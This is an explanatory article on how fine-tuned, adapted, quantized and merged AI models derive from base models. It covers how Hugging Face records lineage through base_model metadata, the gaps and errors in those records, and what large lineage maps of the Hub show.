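# Model derivation graphs: tracing fine-tuned and merged AI models back to their base models

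## What does it mean for one AI model to derive from another?

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. The language model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan for multiplying and adding them, the weights determine what the model produces. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, or alter the weights and publish the result as a new model. Developers constantly publish such models on model hubs, which are websites for publishing and downloading models. The largest is Hugging Face.

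A derivation graph shows which AI models derive from which others. Each model is a point, and an arrow runs from it to every model that someone made from its weights. The model at the tail of an arrow is the parent, or base model, and the one at the head is its child.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as derived from another if its makers took the other model's weights and then trained them further, quantized them (stored them at lower precision) or merged them with other weights. Reusing an architecture or code does not count, and neither does imitating another model's behaviour, because the rule requires copied weights. The team wrote this rule for the annotators who traced the origins of 2,875 heavily downloaded models by hand.

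### Why developers adapt models

Training from scratch starts with random weights. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. DeepSeek pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that pre-training took 2,664,000 of the 2,788,000 chip-hours used in total, and that the total cost was $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The later training that turned the raw model into a usable assistant took 5,000 chip-hours.

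DeepSeek then built a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on the same pre-trained weights. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, about 5% of the earlier cost. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, shows a wider gap. It lists about 6 million chip-hours for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model trained from scratch, and about 76,000 for Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B, whose makers adapted Meta's Llama to Southeast Asian languages. The ratio of 80 to 1 is approximate because the two teams used somewhat different chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that pre-training took about 235,000 of the project's 250,000 chip-hours, while the final fine-tuning and alignment took 4,000.

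Adaptation can take a significant share of the total time. *Olmo 3* (2025) needed about 9 of its 56 days for post-training, partly because theory gives little guidance on the right settings and each stage had to run several times. Small models can also be cheap to train from scratch. *Puro-2B* (2026) trained a model of about two billion weights on consumer graphics cards for under $5,090. Cost alone no longer forces anyone to start from someone else's weights at that size, though it still does for nearly everyone at 70 billion.

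### The four operations

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation distinguishes four relations between a model and the parent its uploader names in the `base_model` field: fine-tune, adapter, quantization and merge. Each affects the weights differently.

Write θ for the full list of weights in the base model. Fine-tuning means training the base further on new data. Afterwards any weight may have moved, so the child's weights are

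θ_child = θ + Δ

where Δ is a list of changes as long as θ itself. The amount of extra training makes no difference to the label. A few thousand customer-service chats produce a fine-tune, and so did the 200 billion tokens of further pre-training that went into Llama-SEA-LION.

An adapter restricts Δ. A network keeps its weights in rectangular tables, or matrices, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original matrix W₀ untouched while learning a change that is the product of two thin ones:

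W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, with r (the rank) far smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an unrestricted change has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536 if r = 8. However, BA can express only changes of rank r or less, in effect changes built from r basic patterns. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Developers usually publish only B and A, so users must download the base model separately to run them. But anyone can add BA to W₀ and upload the full result, which then looks like any other fine-tune.

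Quantization usually involves no new training at all. The software replaces each weight w by the nearest multiple of a step size s:

w → s × round(w / s)

With a step of s = 0.1, a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.1 and a weight of −0.47 becomes −0.5. Practical schemes choose a separate step for each small block of weights. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 at 4 bits, so a model that needed a specialised machine can run on a good laptop. The quantized copy is again θ + Δ, but here Δ is rounding error rather than a deliberate change. Rounding discards information, so the original weights cannot be recovered from the copy.

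A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually without further training. The simplest kind is a weighted average, αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂. A second kind works with the changes. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector of a fine-tune as its weights minus those of its base:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

The merge is then the base plus a scaled sum of task vectors, which *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes in general form, here in the notation used above:

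θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

In a toy model with only two weights, the base is (1, 2), and two developers fine-tune it separately, ending at (2, 2) and (1, 4). The plain average of the two fine-tunes is (1.5, 3). Their task vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and adding both in full to the base gives (2, 4). The average follows the same formula with each λ set to one half instead of one, so it keeps only half of each developer's changes. Keeping more of the changes is not always better, because the combined step may overshoot. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing candidate values on held-out data.

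Adding task vectors works better than one might expect. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, on eight tasks, such as reading traffic signs and classifying satellite pictures. A model made by adding two of the task vectors had, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two models fine-tuned for those tasks. A model made with all eight had 91.2% of the specialists' accuracy. They also considered 427 fine-tunes of the language model T5 that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. For each of four language tasks, they added the most helpful task vector from these models to their own fine-tune. This raised the average score slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6, without access to the other people's training data.

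### Why merging usually needs a shared ancestor

The formulas can be applied to any two models of the same architecture, because the lists have the same length. However, the resulting model usually does not work unless the two models descend from a common base.

A position in a model's list of weights has no fixed meaning. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) points out that shuffling the neurons inside a hidden layer changes the raw weights but not the function. Averaging the weights of two models can therefore fail even when both compute the same function. Consider a network with one input x and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by an incoming weight and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. With incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1),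 the network returns x. Swapping the two neurons changes both lists to (−1, 1), and the network still returns x. Averaging the original and swapped networks makes every weight zero, so the merged network returns zero for every input.

Two models trained separately from random starting points end up with their neurons in unrelated orders, so averaging the models mixes weights that do not correspond. Fine-tunes of one base start with the same arrangement and mostly keep it. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that adding two task vectors to a base produces a model whose internal signals are roughly the sum of the signals in two models that each received one vector, so each skill survives the combination fairly intact. Shared ancestry is a strong practical requirement but not an absolute one, because there are techniques for reordering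 one network's neurons to match another's before averaging.

This has a useful consequence for anyone reading a hub: a merge that works is itself some evidence that its parents are related.

### Trees, and what merges do to them

As long as developers only fine-tune, adapt and quantize, every new model has exactly one parent and the graph is a tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) defines this structure formally. A model tree has one root, a pre-trained model that was not fine-tuned from another model. Every other model has one parent and a single path leading to it from the root. The earlier models on that path are its ancestors, and the number of arrows in the path is its depth, or generation. A hub holds many such trees, one for each root.

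The graph uses arrows because derivation runs one way. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and leaves the parent unchanged, so the child can inherit a flaw from the parent, but a flaw introduced in the child cannot affect the parent. Ogawa and colleagues stress that showing two models to be similar is therefore not enough. Similarity is symmetric, so it doesn't show which model came first, and someone checking a licence or tracing a vulnerability needs to know that.

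A merged model has two or more parents, so a derivation graph that includes merges is not a tree. For example, *Qwen2.5-Math-DeepSeekR1-Sens-7B* is a published merge of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is itself a child of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. (Its maker wanted shorter answers. The merge uses about 700 tokens on average, compared with 2,826 for the DeepSeek model, and loses 2.5 points of accuracy.) The merge is one generation from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by the direct path and two generations by the path through the DeepSeek model, so its generation no longer has a single value.

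Even with merges, a derivation graph has no cycles, because nobody can make a model out of weights that do not exist yet. Horwitz and colleagues define their atlas of models as a directed acyclic graph, in which each point is a model at a specific moment in its training and each arrow represents a change of weights. If a point instead stood for a name on a hub, the graph could contain a cycle. For example, if the owner of model A replaced its files with a fine-tune of A's own child B, the graph would show A descending from B and B from A. Researchers who want a simpler structure, in which each model has at most one parent, can leave merges out, as Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) do in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* when they compare parents with children.

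### Hard cases

If a laboratory trains Llama's published architecture from random weights on its own text, the resulting model is a new root under Longpre and colleagues' rule, even if it has the same layers, the same code and a similar name.

Derivation does not imply resemblance either. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, computed the task vector and subtracted it from the base. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss in ability to predict ordinary text. The resulting model's weights came from both the base and the toxic fine-tune, so under the rule it is a child of both, even though the subtraction was meant to make it unlike the toxic fine-tune.

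In a task-vector merge, the base model can be counted as a parent or only as a more distant ancestor. In the toy example, the merged weights (2, 4) equal the first fine-tune plus the second minus the base. Because the calculation uses the base's weights directly, a strict reading of the rule would make the base a third parent, but an uploader may well name only the two fine-tunes. The choice affects counts of parents and children but not the list of ancestors.

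Distillation is the hardest case to fit into the definition. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student comes to behave like the teacher in some respects, but no weights pass between them, and they can differ completely in size and architecture. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek trained the six distilled versions of R1 it released. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the company fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B for two to three passes over about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The other five started from other Qwen models or from Llama. The 7B model thus has one parent in weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and another in training data, DeepSeek-R1. The derivation graph shows it as a fine-tune of Qwen, with no arrow from R1, although a reader could easily take it for a smaller R1 because of its name.

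R1 itself has a similarly mixed history. DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by training DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone, and says the R1 pipeline carried over R1-Zero's reasoning ability. But DeepSeek started both of R1's supervised training stages from the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base, so R1's weights derive from that base model rather than from R1-Zero.

For someone asking where a style of reasoning came from, a graph with no arrow from R1 to its distilled versions leaves out the most important fact about them. But adding that arrow would be wrong in a graph meant to show which weights a model contains, and the formulas for merging would fail along it. The scheme of Horwitz and colleagues can record both facts, since each arrow can carry a description of the training data behind the change. The arrow from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its child would then list R1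 as the source of the data.

That extra description is useful for *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, an open attempt to replicate DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its developers trained a slightly modified Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The two distilled models share an ancestor, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and learned from the same teacher, but neither is a fine-tune of the other. Someone who compared only their answers might conclude that one was.

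## How do model hubs record a model's parents, and what do the records miss?

Hugging Face relies on uploaders to state what their models derive from. A model's repository can include a model card, a `README.md` file that describes the model, and the card can start with a block of machine-readable metadata. Uploaders can name the model's parents in the block's `base_model` field. Large derivation graphs of the Hugging Face Hub come mostly from this field, so they repeat uploaders' omissions and errors.

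### From a line of metadata to a model tree

According to the Hugging Face documentation, the `base_model` field can hold one model identifier or a list of them. An identifier consists of an owner and a model name, as in `HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta`. The Hub infers the model's relation to its parent and labels it `finetune`, `adapter`, `quantized` or `merge`. An uploader can instead state the relation in a second field, `base_model_relation`.

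The Hub uses these lines to compute tags, short labels that people and programs can search. It also displays the parent on the child's page and lets visitors list all the models recorded as children of a given parent. Hugging Face calls this display a model tree, even when it includes merges.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, give an example that runs over two generations. Eagle2.5-8B is an Nvidia model that works with both images and text. Two of its parents, written in the Hub's format, are:

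```
base_model:
- google/siglip2-so400m-patch16-512
- Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct
```

The second name leads to the page of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's chat model. That model's metadata lists `Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B` as its parent, with the relation `finetune`. Eagle2.5-8B is therefore a grandchild of Qwen2.5-7B, although its metadata need not mention Qwen2.5-7B. Each card covers only one generation, so tracing the full ancestry requires following the links card by card, and the search stops at any card that has no parent entry.

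The example also shows how loose the labels are. Wei and colleagues' graph records Eagle2.5-8B as a `merge`, but Nvidia joined SigLIP 2, an image encoder, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, as separate components of a larger system. Their weights could not have been averaged, as a reader might assume from the label.

A different field, `new_version`, links a model to its successor. This isn't a derivation link, because a developer can train version 4 from the original base model without using version 3's weights.

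### Earlier ways of tracking lineage

In 2023, a user of Hugging Face's forum requested a feature resembling the model tree. In the post, *Add an ability to mark model as child model*, the user counted 11 methods of quantizing a model, so that every fine-tune could appear on the Hub in 11 further copies, and complained that finding models had become impossible. The user wanted the page for Llama 13B to list all its "daughter models", such as Alpaca, and the page for Alpaca to list the quantized copies. The aim was to help people find the right file to download. An incomplete record works reasonably well for that, but much less well for tracing a flaw or a licence.

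Bommasani and colleagues introduced Ecosystem Graphs in 2023 to show how datasets, models and applications depend on one another, according to Wei and colleagues. Ecosystem Graphs cover more than a derivation graph, which traces only copied weights and so leaves out datasets and applications.

Hobbyists wrote their own tools, including mlabonne's *model-family-tree*, a web application on the Hub. A later desktop version, *Model Family Tree*, starts from any model identifier, fetches the model's card and any merge recipe, and draws the family it finds. It colours models with permissive licences green, those with restrictive licences red, and those with an unknown licence or no card gray. The program automates the card-by-card search described above, so it depends on the same entries.

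### Who fills in the field

An uploader can type the entry by hand, but software often writes it. Hugging Face notes that many libraries add metadata automatically during upload. An adapter is useless without its base model, so PEFT, a common library for training adapters, stores the base model's name in the adapter's configuration file. Wei and colleagues used that file as a fallback for models without a `base_model` tag. Adapters are the largest group of derived models in their graph, with 270,177, followed by 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantizations and 14,455 merges. Automatic recording may account for some of that lead.

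Developers usually merge models with mergekit, which generates a model card along with the merged weights. The uploader can keep, edit or rewrite the card. The generated card lists the parents in the merge's configuration, but only those that have an identifier on the Hub. If a developer merges a public model with a private fine-tune stored on a local disk, the list omits the fine-tune.

Some missing entries can be added later. Librarian Bot, an automated account on the Hub, reads the configuration file that mergekit leaves in a repository and proposes a `base_model` entry to the owner. Hugging Face staff have also proposed entries by hand. For example, Tom Aarsen proposed the missing line in *Add `base_model` to let HF make a link between the models*, and the owner accepted it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face ran a volunteer sprint in which people submitted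 such corrections one at a time.

Cards on ModelScope, the Chinese hub, can carry the same two fields. For example, nunchaku-tech published a compressed version of the image generator Qwen-Image there with `Qwen/Qwen-Image` as its `base_model` and `quantized` as its `base_model_relation`. Developers can therefore use one card on both sites, but any mistake in it then appears on both. OpenCSG, which runs a smaller hub, also builds the links in its *Model Tree* mainly from `README` metadata.

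### How much of the Hub the record covers

Most models on Hugging Face have no recorded parent. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) found that 117,245 of 760,460 models (15%) declared a base model in metadata collected in July 2024. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the count in March 2026, when the hub had more than three times as many models. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool on the Hub, shows a higher share than either paper.

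| Date of the data | Source | Models counted | Share with a recorded parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Stalnaker and colleagues | 760,460 | 15.4% |
| Not stated | Librarian Bots | 886,925 | 37.95% |
| February 2026 | Wei and colleagues | 2,556,240 | 29.4% |
| March 2026 | Lan and colleagues | 2,751,212 | 25.8% |

The 37.95% is the least useful of these figures because it covers less than a third of the number of models on the Hub in March 2026 (336,632 with base-model information and 550,293 without). The tool must be showing either an old snapshot or only part of the Hub.

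The two figures from 2026 are closer together, but they can't both be based on the same definition. Lan and colleagues' share works out at about 710,000 models. Wei and colleagues had already found links for 750,495 a month earlier, and uploaders are unlikely to have deleted 40,000 entries in between. Wei and colleagues probably found more because they searched several metadata fields in turn. A fair estimate for early 2026 is that 25% to 30% of models have a recorded parent, which is well above the share in 2024 but still leaves roughly two million models without one.

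An empty parent field is not always an omission, since a model trained from scratch has no parent to name. Stalnaker and colleagues list the ten most common model names on the Hub, and six of them, such as `ppo-LunarLander-v2` and `q-FrozenLake-v1-4x4-noSlippery`, belong to standard exercises in which a beginner trains a small game-playing program from scratch. Those six names account for about 18,000 models, or 2.4% of the total. Lan and colleagues' estimate that fine-tuned models made up 99.6% of the Hub by 2025 therefore seems too high. It would mean that nearly every empty field omits a real parent, but the true share of models without a parent, though unknown, is larger than the 0.4% their estimate leaves.

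Missing datasets are a better measure of how much uploaders leave out than missing parents, because nearly every model has training data. Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 9.9% of models declared a dataset, so it is reasonable to assume that most models listing no parent do have one.

Lineage metadata is more common for popular models, but Lan and colleagues found it missing from 54.3% of the top fifth of models by downloads. Below the 40th percentile, the missing share was above 88% throughout. A graph built from this metadata therefore describes widely used models better than the Hub as a whole.

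Stalnaker and colleagues also suspect that the records miss some links between a developer's own models. In 82.9% of the lineages they traced, the owner of the last model owned none of the earlier ones. Developers may prefer to build on other people's work, but they may also neglect to fill in the field when the parent is their own earlier model. If so, the graph would miss a developer's successive versions more often than it misses borrowing between developers.

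Some models with an empty field name their parent in the text of the card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how well that text can replace the metadata. The benchmark has 2,055 test cases, each asking for the base model of a derived model, and its creators had removed the metadata block from the cards. A simple program that took the first model identifier in the remaining text was right in 54.2% of cases, while a trained method that used only the structure of the graph ranked the right answer first in 44.2%. Searching the card text could therefore fill many gaps, but the success rate would probably be lower for models with an empty field. The benchmark covers only models whose parent is known, and people who document the parent in one place are more likely to mention it in another.

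### Errors in the entries that exist

A correctly formatted entry can still name a model's grandparent as its parent. Lan and colleagues report that users often copy metadata from other repositories. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and uses its card as a template. The copied card names Qwen2.5-7B as the parent. Unless the developer changes that line, the new model appears in the graph as a sibling of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead of its child. Users can still trace the new model to the correct root and see which company made it, but anyone looking for every model that inherited a flaw from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would miss it.

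Whether uploaders name a model's immediate parent or its original base model can greatly change the apparent depth of a family. The longest lineage in the July 2024 data has 40 models. It begins with Cohere's Command R, and an account called Citaman owns the other 39, which run from `command-r-39-layer` down to `command-r-1-layer`. Stalnaker suggests in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* that each may be an improved or updated version, though the names look more like layers were removed one at a time. In either case, the chain is long because Citaman named the immediate parent every time. If each card had named Command R instead, the graph would show 39 children of one model and no chain longer than two models.

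The records can also lose a model's origin when a re-uploaded copy doesn't declare its parent. Unsloth is a community account that publishes quantized copies of well-known models, ready for further training. In the July 2024 data, its 4-bit copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B was the fifth most frequently named base model, with 2,363 children. Those children were right to name it if they started from that file. But Stalnaker and colleagues note that none of the ten most frequently named base models, including this copy, declared a parent. The graph therefore had no link from the copy's children to Meta. Re-uploading has since become more important. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 report in which Hugging Face ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hub.

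Names also go out of date. The Hub gives every model a permanent internal identifier, but Stalnaker and colleagues found no uploader who used one to refer to a parent. Uploaders use the readable name, which changes whenever the owner renames the model or the account. The team found 596 renamed models, among them `aaditya/openbiollm-llama3-70b`, which became `aaditya/Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B`. Hugging Face redirects the old page to the new one, and often that redirect is the only way to match the two names. Another 2,501 entries matched no model the team could find. The owners may have deleted the parents or made them private, or the uploaders may have mistyped the names.

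In another 16,477 cases, the uploader left out the parent model's owner. For example, `roberta-base` most likely refers to Facebook's model, but 39 other models on the Hub had the same name. Stalnaker and colleagues assumed the uploader meant the most popular candidate. This is sensible for a census, although it slightly biases the graph towards well-known models.

A few entries are impossible. In 675 cases, a model's record listed the model as its own parent, and in nine longer loops, a chain of parents led back to the model it started from. The record of one otherwise carefully documented model listed the same parent 64 times. These errors are few, but a very simple automatic check would have caught them, so they are good evidence that the Hub was not checking entries.

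A merged model's record can omit some of its parents. If the uploader of a two-parent merge names only one, the Hub has no list of parents to identify it as a merge, and the model can look like an ordinary fine-tune. Of the models in the 2024 data that declared any parent, 95.2% declared exactly one. Most of those entries are surely correct, but the field doesn't show whether an entry is complete.

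A record can name the correct parent but misstate how the model was derived from it. Snider and Virgil corrected metadata for a family of models built on Google's Gemma 4, where one model was labelled a quantization of its parent although its makers had changed its behaviour by further training. Their corrected lineage also gives the label `finetune` to a "namespace fork", a version of Gemma under their own account. If that version is an unchanged copy, none of the Hub's four labels fits it.

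None of the labels fits distillation either, in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs. Stalnaker and colleagues found 1,416 cases in which an uploader had entered a model in the field meant for training datasets. Some are probably mistakes, but others may be attempts to record distillation in the closest available field.

### Why errors survive

A Python program often comes with a file that names the packages it needs, and the installer reads the file and downloads them. If a name is wrong, the installation fails and someone fixes it. Stalnaker points out that model cards have no comparable check. A fine-tune contains all its own weights, so it runs equally well whether its `base_model` entry is right, wrong or missing. Partly for this reason, Stalnaker concludes that model cards are not yet reliable enough to serve as bills of materials, the component lists companies use to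 check software. Adapters are a partial exception, because software that loads an adapter needs to find the right base model.

Access rules are a smaller obstacle. Stalnaker and colleagues could not get the metadata of 7,258 models, just under 1% of the total, through the Hub's programming interface. In nearly all cases, this was because the owner required users to accept terms first. Many of these models came from companies such as Google and Meta or were built on their models, so some of the affected cards are important for tracing ancestry. The team recovered what it could from the web pages.

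Gaps in the records cause problems for anyone who relies on them. For a licence audit, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, followed `base_model` entries upward to find the ancestors of 148,729 models. The search added only 3,517 models that were not already in the sample. Many popular ancestors were presumably in it from the start, but this method cannot find an ancestor that nobody named. Lan and colleagues describe a problem with storage. An earlier system, ZipLLM, saves space by storing a fine-tune as its differences from its base. Where the metadata is missing, ZipLLM has to compare the new model with one candidate after another, reading every byte of each, which is impractical for millions of models.

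Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026) describes a switch, introduced in May 2026, that hides fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations on the Hub. If the switch relies on the declared relations, as the model tree does, it has the same limitation, and a fine-tune that declares no parent will remain listed among the original models.

The checks described so far cannot show how often a plausible entry is false. Stalnaker and colleagues could detect a name that matched nothing or a model listed as its own parent, but they compared only names, not weights. If an uploader trains on one model and names another existing model as the parent, the entry passes these checks. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the system as running on honour. To test their own method of detecting parentage from weights, they did not rely on the field and instead used 15 models whose publishers had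 documented the parentage in technical reports and release notes.

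## What shape do the derivation graphs have?

Recorded families of models are mostly wide and shallow. A popular base model has hundreds or thousands of direct children, and few of those children have any of their own. A few lines of descent are much deeper, and models with several parents connect many of the families. Researchers know this from large maps of the recorded part of Hugging Face.

Laufer and colleagues downloaded the metadata and model cards of all 1.86 million models on the Hub in mid-2025. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) collected about 400,000 recorded links and drew part of the resulting graph in *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, an early version of their work on the atlas. Rahman, Gao and Ji (2025) added datasets as points in *HuggingGraph*, so an arrow can also run from a dataset to a model trained on it. Wei and colleagues made the newest of the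 four maps.

| Map | Date of the data | Points | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | Early 2025 | 63,000 models drawn | 65,000 drawn |
| Rahman and colleagues | June 2025 | 334,020 models, 68,634 datasets | 462,524 |
| Laufer and colleagues | July 2025 | 1.86 million models, most without links | 191,072 (fine-tuning only) |
| Wei and colleagues | February 2026 | 685,139 models | 682,785 |

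Link counts are hard to compare. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reuses the July 2025 data and gives 3.02 million links. Wei and colleagues found less than a quarter as many seven months later, when the Hub was larger, so the higher figure probably includes repeated or indirect links. The maps also go out of date quickly. Over three weeks in the summer of 2025, Rahman and colleagues saw users add about 3,840 models a day and delete about 780.

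### Wide families, short lines

The family of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 shows the usual pattern on a small scale. In Laufer and colleagues' data, it has 147 models in five generations. The base model has eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, so the other 128 models in the family descend from those two.

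The whole dataset shows a similar pattern. Of the 191,072 models with a recorded fine-tuning parent, 40,922 (21%) have a recorded grandparent and 10,965 (6%) have a recorded great-grandparent. Laufer and colleagues counted 119.8 million pairs of siblings, an average of about 1,250 siblings per fine-tune. Most parents have far fewer children than that. The average is high because a parent with several thousand children adds several thousand fine-tunes to the count, each with several thousand siblings.

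Whether a model has children depends a lot on the operation that produced it. Laufer and colleagues left adapters and quantizations out of their analysis of inheritance because these are much less likely than fine-tunes to have children. Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.41% of quantizations have none. A developer who wants to train a model further will usually start from the full-precision weights.

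A few lines, including the series of Command R copies described earlier, reach nearly 40 generations. In Rahman and colleagues' list of the models with the most ancestors, the next-longest chains have 20 steps, and several entries come from a single series with names such as `clinical_259k` and `clinical_260k`. These look like successive saves from one project rather than many developers building on each other's work. *HuggingGraph* also reports 34 generations of descendants below Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. This conflicts with the list, because a model 34 generations down would have at least 34 ancestors and should appear near the top. The paper's depth figures are therefore best treated as rough.

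The ten largest families grow along an S-shaped curve, with new derivatives appearing slowly at first, then quickly, then tapering off. Laufer and colleagues compare this pattern to the spread of other innovations through a network. Growth probably tapers off because developers move to a newer base model, though the curves alone don't show this.

Wei and colleagues asked how often a derived model takes over from its parent as the starting point for later work. Only 29,286 models in their network, about 4%, have both a recorded parent and a recorded child. For each of these they counted the models that appeared in the following 90 days and computed a Model Disruption Index:

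MDI = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

Here X is the number of new models made from the child model but not its parent, Z is the number made from the parent but not the child, and Y is the number made from both. The index runs from −1, when everyone keeps building on the parent, to 1, when everyone switches to the child. The mean was −0.53, and the largest cluster was at about −1.

Wei and colleagues take this as a sign of strong path dependence, but the low values are partly a result of how the index is calculated. If a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B gains 50 children in 90 days, which would be a great success, while Qwen2.5-7B gains 1,000, the index is −0.90. In a large family, every new sibling lowers the index of all the siblings released in the previous 90 days, and only a few of them can attract more children than the parent they share. The index is more useful for comparing models with each other.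 Fine-tunes score highest and adapters lowest, which fits the finding that adapters rarely have children.

### Language models and image models

Depth in the atlas varies by field. Horwitz and colleagues measured the distance to the root for over 314,000 models. More than 96% of computer vision models were one step from the root, compared with 55% of language models. Over 5% of language models were at least five steps away.

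Developers in the two fields also use different operations. Merging is about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. Quantization is also routine for language models but accounts for less than 0.15% of vision models. The exception is the image generator Flux, which has 12 billion weights and is large enough to be worth compressing. Within vision, developers mostly train adapters for image generators and mostly fine-tune classifiers in full. The share of adapters has risen from about half of the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to nearly all of those of newer generators.

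Horwitz and colleagues suggest that language researchers prefer to refine existing models step by step, while vision researchers prefer to move to new base models. In a commentary on the atlas, manlius cautions that a pattern in a network does not identify its cause, and the two fields differ in costs, tasks and software. Release practices could also explain some of the difference between their graphs. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-7B and then a chat version made from it, so a fine-tune of the chat version is two steps from the root. If an image generator is released in a single version, its fine-tunes are one step from the root, even if their makers work in the same way.

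### One large connected group

Models with several parents join many of the otherwise separate trees. In Wei and colleagues' network, 299,490 models (43.7%) belong to a single connected group if one ignores the direction of the arrows. The rest are in more than 29,000 small groups.

Merges make up only about 2% of the network but strongly affect its shape. A tree with n models has n − 1 links, so any extra links must come from models with more than one parent. The large group has 24,531 extra links, about 91% of all those in the network, so combining models is concentrated there. Laufer and colleagues had suggested that as merging spreads, nearly all models could end up in one connected group.

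Two models in the group may have no common ancestor, so membership is weak evidence of shared weights. The group includes Qwen1.5-7B as well as BERT and GPT-2, two older language models. BERT and GPT-2 have different architectures, so their weights can't be averaged. Some of the connections must therefore run through systems that contain several models as separate parts, like Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, or through mistaken entries.

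Adding datasets connects more of the graph, because models from unrelated families can share training data. In *HuggingGraph*, the largest group holds 61.4% of all points. Rahman and colleagues also applied their method to Kaggle, a data science site. They found 2,640 usable models and 137 usable datasets there, but the largest group had only 65 points. They report no merges on Kaggle. This fits the idea that merges keep the Hub's graph connected, although the Kaggle graph is also much smaller and has few datasets.

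All ten of the datasets that *HuggingGraph* ranks as most used have names that look like model names, such as `Starling-LM-7B-alpha` and `TinyLlama-1.1B-v1.0`. Rahman and colleagues probably recorded many links between models as links from datasets, so their map is more reliable for models than for datasets. The top entry, `Mistral-v0.1`, has exactly 300 fine-tunes, 300 adapters and 300 merges, and the second has exactly 300 fine-tunes and 300 adapters, which suggests that the collection process stopped at 300 results.

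Researchers who want reliable links to data still tend to record them by hand, which limits the size of the graph. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), an early catalogue of datasets, models and applications, had 262 entries and 356 dependencies in March 2023. *Model Maps* (2026) uses developers' technical reports to document 15 families of language models from 13 organisations.

### Do siblings resemble each other more than their parent?

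For their best-known result, on family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues treated a model's metadata as its DNA and compared models by the words in it. They represented each model as a list of numbers, one per term. Each number is how often the term appears in the model's metadata multiplied by how rare it is across the Hub. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms.

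As expected, models in the same family were much more similar than random pairs. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than either was to the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If a parent has ten traits and each child changes one at random, each child shares nine traits with the parent, but two siblings usually share only eight. Siblings can be closer only if they tend to change in the same direction. For example, if a parent lists ten languages and both children list only English, the children match each other and differ from the parent.

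Laufer and colleagues conclude that the mutations are fast and directed. This is right about the metadata, but some of the metadata has little to do with developers' choices. Every recorded fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B has a tag such as `base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B`, which Qwen2.5-7B itself lacks. They do not describe removing these tags before the comparison. If they kept them, siblings had some matching terms simply because they had the same parent.

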